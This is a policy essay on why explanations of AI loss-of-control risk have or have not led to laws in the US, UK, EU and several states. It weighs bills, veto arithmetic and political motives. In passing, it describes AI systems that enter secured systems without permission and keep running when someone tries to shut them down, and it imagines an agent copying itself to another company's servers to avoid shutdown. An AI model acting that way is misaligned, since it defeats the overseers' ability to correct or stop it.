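Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for holding off on restrictions in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to notice problems and respond. They call a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its probability is zero. They also think restrictions carry risks, because allowing only a few companies to build powerful models would give those companies power and make everyone else depend on them. They prefer resilience, their term for measures that help society cope with whatever happens, and they want governments to collect better evidence.

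Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a very high standard of proof makes governments neglect dangers that are hard to study. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. The researchers point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests also demanded more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that a government that wants evidence should first pass rules that produce it, and list 15 goals for such rules.

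Both sides would accept today's evidence as enough to justify incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, but they disagree about limits on development. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of extinction that rest on expert judgement, so it is hard to see what could satisfy them before a serious accident. Senator Bernie Sanders needs much less evidence. In a December statement that NDTV Profit reproduces, he allows that the experts' fears may be misplaced, but wants a pause anyway because he "would rather be safe than sorry". His standard could justify banning any technology that enough experts feared, while theirs could leave a government waiting for a disaster that it cannot undo. This is the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, and explaining the threat model more clearly does not resolve it.

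The dispute continues in draft laws, which propose different legal tests for halting a model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft with a stricter test. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models*, which relays a Politico report, says the government would have to show a federal judge, who would then decide, a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries.

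Both tests work for a model that is about to help someone attack a power grid. They work much less well for a model that speeds up AI research, because the harm might come a year later, from a successor that nobody has built yet. An official could hardly call that harm imminent until most of the time for preventing it had passed. Legislators who choose the word "imminent" are therefore prioritising the first kind of threat over the second, whether or not they realise it.

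### The "hoax" and the race with China

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 14 September, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy" rather than asking for more proof. He compared them to the investigation of his links with Russia and to climate change, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In another post he mocked the idea that robots would march into American cities.

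The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the public had "seen this movie before" and that what Trump called a hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Johnson was rejecting a forecast, and neither he nor Trump addressed the claim that a capable system might have reason to resist correction. The main threat models do not involve robots marching into cities.

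A better explanation might correct that picture, but Trump has other reasons for his position that don't depend on how AI systems acquire goals. Basu lists a race with China that America is winning, a building boom, a rising stock market and technology executives who compete for the president's attention. In posts quoted in the Hindustan Times article *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, Trump predicted that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history and wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

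Johnson relied more heavily on the argument about competition with China. If Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, he told CNN, "we will lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American (The Straits Times). Someone who fully understands the loss-of-control argument could agree with him. Suppose a legislator thinks a pause would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 6 percent but raise the chance of China taking the lead from 20 to 40 percent. The pause would lower one risk by 4 percentage points and raise the other by 20, so it makes sense only if she considers loss of control more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. She might think so if she expects loss of control to cause extinction, but perhaps not if she expects a damaging accident from which people recover.

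The figures are invented, and each is open to argument. A pause in one country might not reduce the first risk at all, because Chinese developers could lose control of their systems too. An agreement with China that both sides could verify would shrink the second risk, which is why the bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would tell the government to seek international agreements. The objection barely applies to the many other measures that would hardly slow American companies. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

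Fear of China can also produce legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding limits on exports of advanced chips to the annual defence bill. The Trump administration has been less consistent. By May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. Fear of China alone is therefore unlikely to explain the administration's opposition to safety rules.

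### Too many remedies

Some members of Congress accept that the danger is real but disagree about what to do. The table lists some proposals circulating in autumn 2026, as Crowell & Moring and Reuters describe them.

| Proposal | Main measure | What it addresses most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until a federal agency exists | Loss of control |
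| Human Control Over AI Act (Ro Khanna, planned) | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place | AI that speeds up its own development |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Several catastrophic risks |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu) | Developers must be able to shut systems down, and the government can order it | Incidents already under way |
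| AI Agent Accountability Act (Josh Hawley, Chris Murphy) | A right to sue over hacking by AI agents | Cyberattacks |
| Senate talks (Thune, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar) | Proof of reasonable precautions; government auditors | Undecided |

Hawley's bill would compensate the victims of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, while Khanna's is meant to stop a process inside the companies before it harms anyone. A legislator who knows the threat models can see that the bills address different problems, so supporting one does not make the other unnecessary.

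A bill's wording matters too. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Existing systems have arguably shown the first two, so the bill could cover models already in use, depending on how it combines its criteria. Gulf News' *Calls grow in Washington to treat AI risks like nuclear weapons controls* reports that Sanders wants prison terms of up to 20 years for violations, which makes a vague definition a serious matter.

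People who take the danger most seriously sometimes oppose a bill because it does too little. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group criticised an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan on those grounds in June. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. Others want lighter rules whatever the risk. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* prefers standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are usually voluntary and which the agency can revise as the technology changes.

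Lawmakers who agree about how AI could cause a catastrophe can still disagree about which level of government should make the rules. The longest-running dispute is over preemption, meaning whether a federal law should override state laws on the same subject. Technology companies say that different rules in every state are expensive to follow. Their opponents fear that Congress would replace state protections with weaker ones. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing new audit, incident-reporting and risk-disclosure requirements on AI developers. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not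 agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to Lau and colleagues.

### After the midterms

When Congress returned in September, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. Senators also left for the recess without advancing a broad AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Instead, Trump signed an accord on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP describes it as largely about voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it leaves room for later regulation. Because the accord doesn't compel anyone to act, Trump could sign it two weeks after the "hoax" posts without conceding anything about extinction.

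On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined the two subjects, so the poll can't show how many were concerned about AI itself. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, but people may oppose data centres because of electricity bills or noise. A congressman who reads the poll as a demand for protection against superintelligence could be wrong about his voters.

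Even if every Democrat in Congress understood the threat model, they might not have the votes to act on it. Trump has suggested that existing law is adequate and that he would not sign new rules, and the new majority is well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a bill backed by every Democrat would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote.

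Responsibility for AI is also split among committees that deal with commerce, security, energy and employment. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the race to lead the Senate Democrats to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and advise Congress when a system malfunctions. A caucus can spread knowledge among members, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.

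Sanders blames campaign contributions and lobbying worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The industry spends heavily but does not always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after a technology trade group asked him to veto it. Money may have more influence over which bills reach a vote, but that influence is much harder to observe.

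In early December, AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. The leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. According to AP, that framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI. A compromise on those terms could pass without addressing loss of control.

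### Britain: supporters without a law

ControlAI has briefed many UK parliamentarians, so the UK should be a good place to see what explaining the argument to lawmakers can achieve. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that about half of the UK lawmakers the group briefs later support its campaign, and that more than 110 have done so. By early December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill on the most advanced AI models.

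Labour's 2024 election manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Hansen, in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, an article in the left-wing magazine Chartist, says the party soon dropped the pledge because it wanted deregulation to support growth. Labour made the pledge before ControlAI began its briefings, and ministers abandoned it as more parliamentarians were hearing the argument. Most of ControlAI's supporters do not sit in the government. They have held debates and proposed amendments, but the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable.

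According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), ministers were still struggling in October 2026 to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, ITPro).

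On 19 October the government then proposed an amendment on AI to its existing Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, leaving the details to later regulations (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Parliament would have almost no time to examine it. She adds that Britain depends on foreign models and already waits longer than the United States for some of them. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that the clause does too little. It would let the government gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but reports of near misses would be voluntary. Miller's company sells AI security, so he has an interest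 in stricter rules.

Miller also describes an exchange in the Commons about a bill that included the phrase "loss of control". When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister presenting the bill could not immediately give one and said he might have to write to her.

By the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had accepted much of the argument. The AI Security Institute wrote to him on 29 November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The letter also called it highly uncertain whether AI systems could eventually build more capable versions of themselves without people, as Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports. The next day Burnham told a committee of MPs that such systems would be a dangerous tipping point and that people must always keep control. A statement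 from the Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), offers a Cabinet committee on AI, £500 million for work including model testing and cyber defence, passage of the cyber bill, and an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. It does not mention a law for the companies that build the most advanced models.

It is unclear what changed Burnham's mind. A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and he suspected that the attackers had used AI. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks both the attack and the letter were needed. An explanation may be most persuasive just after an incident makes people want one, but one case cannot establish that.

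A Commons committee has asked for the missing law and proposed a regulator that could pause risky training and demand independent checks, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee lists ten gaps in current safeguards, including the lack of compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses. Until the government fills that gap, people who want more evidence before they regulate will have to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

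### Places that did pass laws

The European Union, California and New York all passed laws that address catastrophic AI risk before the break-in at Hugging Face, so governments can act without a spectacular incident.

| Law | Catastrophic threats it names | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), with its code of practice (2025) | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | A 2021 proposal about other uses of AI, then the release of ChatGPT |
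| California's SB 53 (2025) | Expert help with such weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI; models that evade control | The veto of a stricter bill, then an expert report |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as California's | Negotiations with the governor, with California's law as a model |

These texts name threats, some quite precisely, but they include little explanation of why a model might evade control. A law has to define the harm and the duty, but it doesn't have to make the case for them. Illinois has also enacted safeguards, and Business Today reports that Democrats in Congress mostly resist attempts to weaken the state laws.

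California is the clearest example of how a bill's demands on companies can affect whether it becomes law. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener got SB 1047 through the legislature. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended more transparency, and Wiener returned with SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed it. The two bills named similar dangers, and the experts' report may have helped the second, but the biggest change was that SB 53 required much less of the companies.

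The EU's first proposal for the AI Act dealt mainly with uses such as hiring and policing. Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT made such models famous, and France, Germany and Italy tried to soften those rules, partly to protect their own AI companies. ChatGPT's popularity and national industrial interests probably shaped the result at least as much as any account of how AI might escape control.

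In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like California's, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with nearly 70 percent of the vote, so sponsoring the bill evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him.

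### What a better explanation could change

These cases are evidence against the idea that poor explanation is the main obstacle. The UK had been promised a frontier AI law before most of the explaining took place, and it still doesn't have one. California legislators got a law passed by changing what it required. In Washington, a bill would still face a veto even if every worried legislator understood and supported it.

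The people who write the laws could benefit most from better explanation. A minister who knew the steps in the argument could have answered Onwurah, perhaps by describing an agent that copies itself to another company's servers to avoid shutdown. A congressional aide who knew them might notice that the word "imminent" could leave out AI that speeds up its own development. A short conversation with the right specialist could fix many of these drafting faults.

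Understanding the argument could also change some lawmakers' minds about the AI race with China. A legislator who realises that the winner could lose control of what it builds may support safety tests at home or talks with Beijing, but she may also decide the risk is worth taking.

Lawmakers who understand the argument can still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, whether Washington or the states should regulate, and which committee should handle the bill. Explaining the argument also won't win the votes of 11 Republican senators unless they are holding back because they don't understand it. An advocate can find out whether a legislator's understanding is the obstacle by asking what he would vote for if he were convinced that the danger was real. If he names a bill, more explanation may win his vote. If he says that China would never stop or that the states should decide,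 the advocate needs to discuss inspections or preemption instead.
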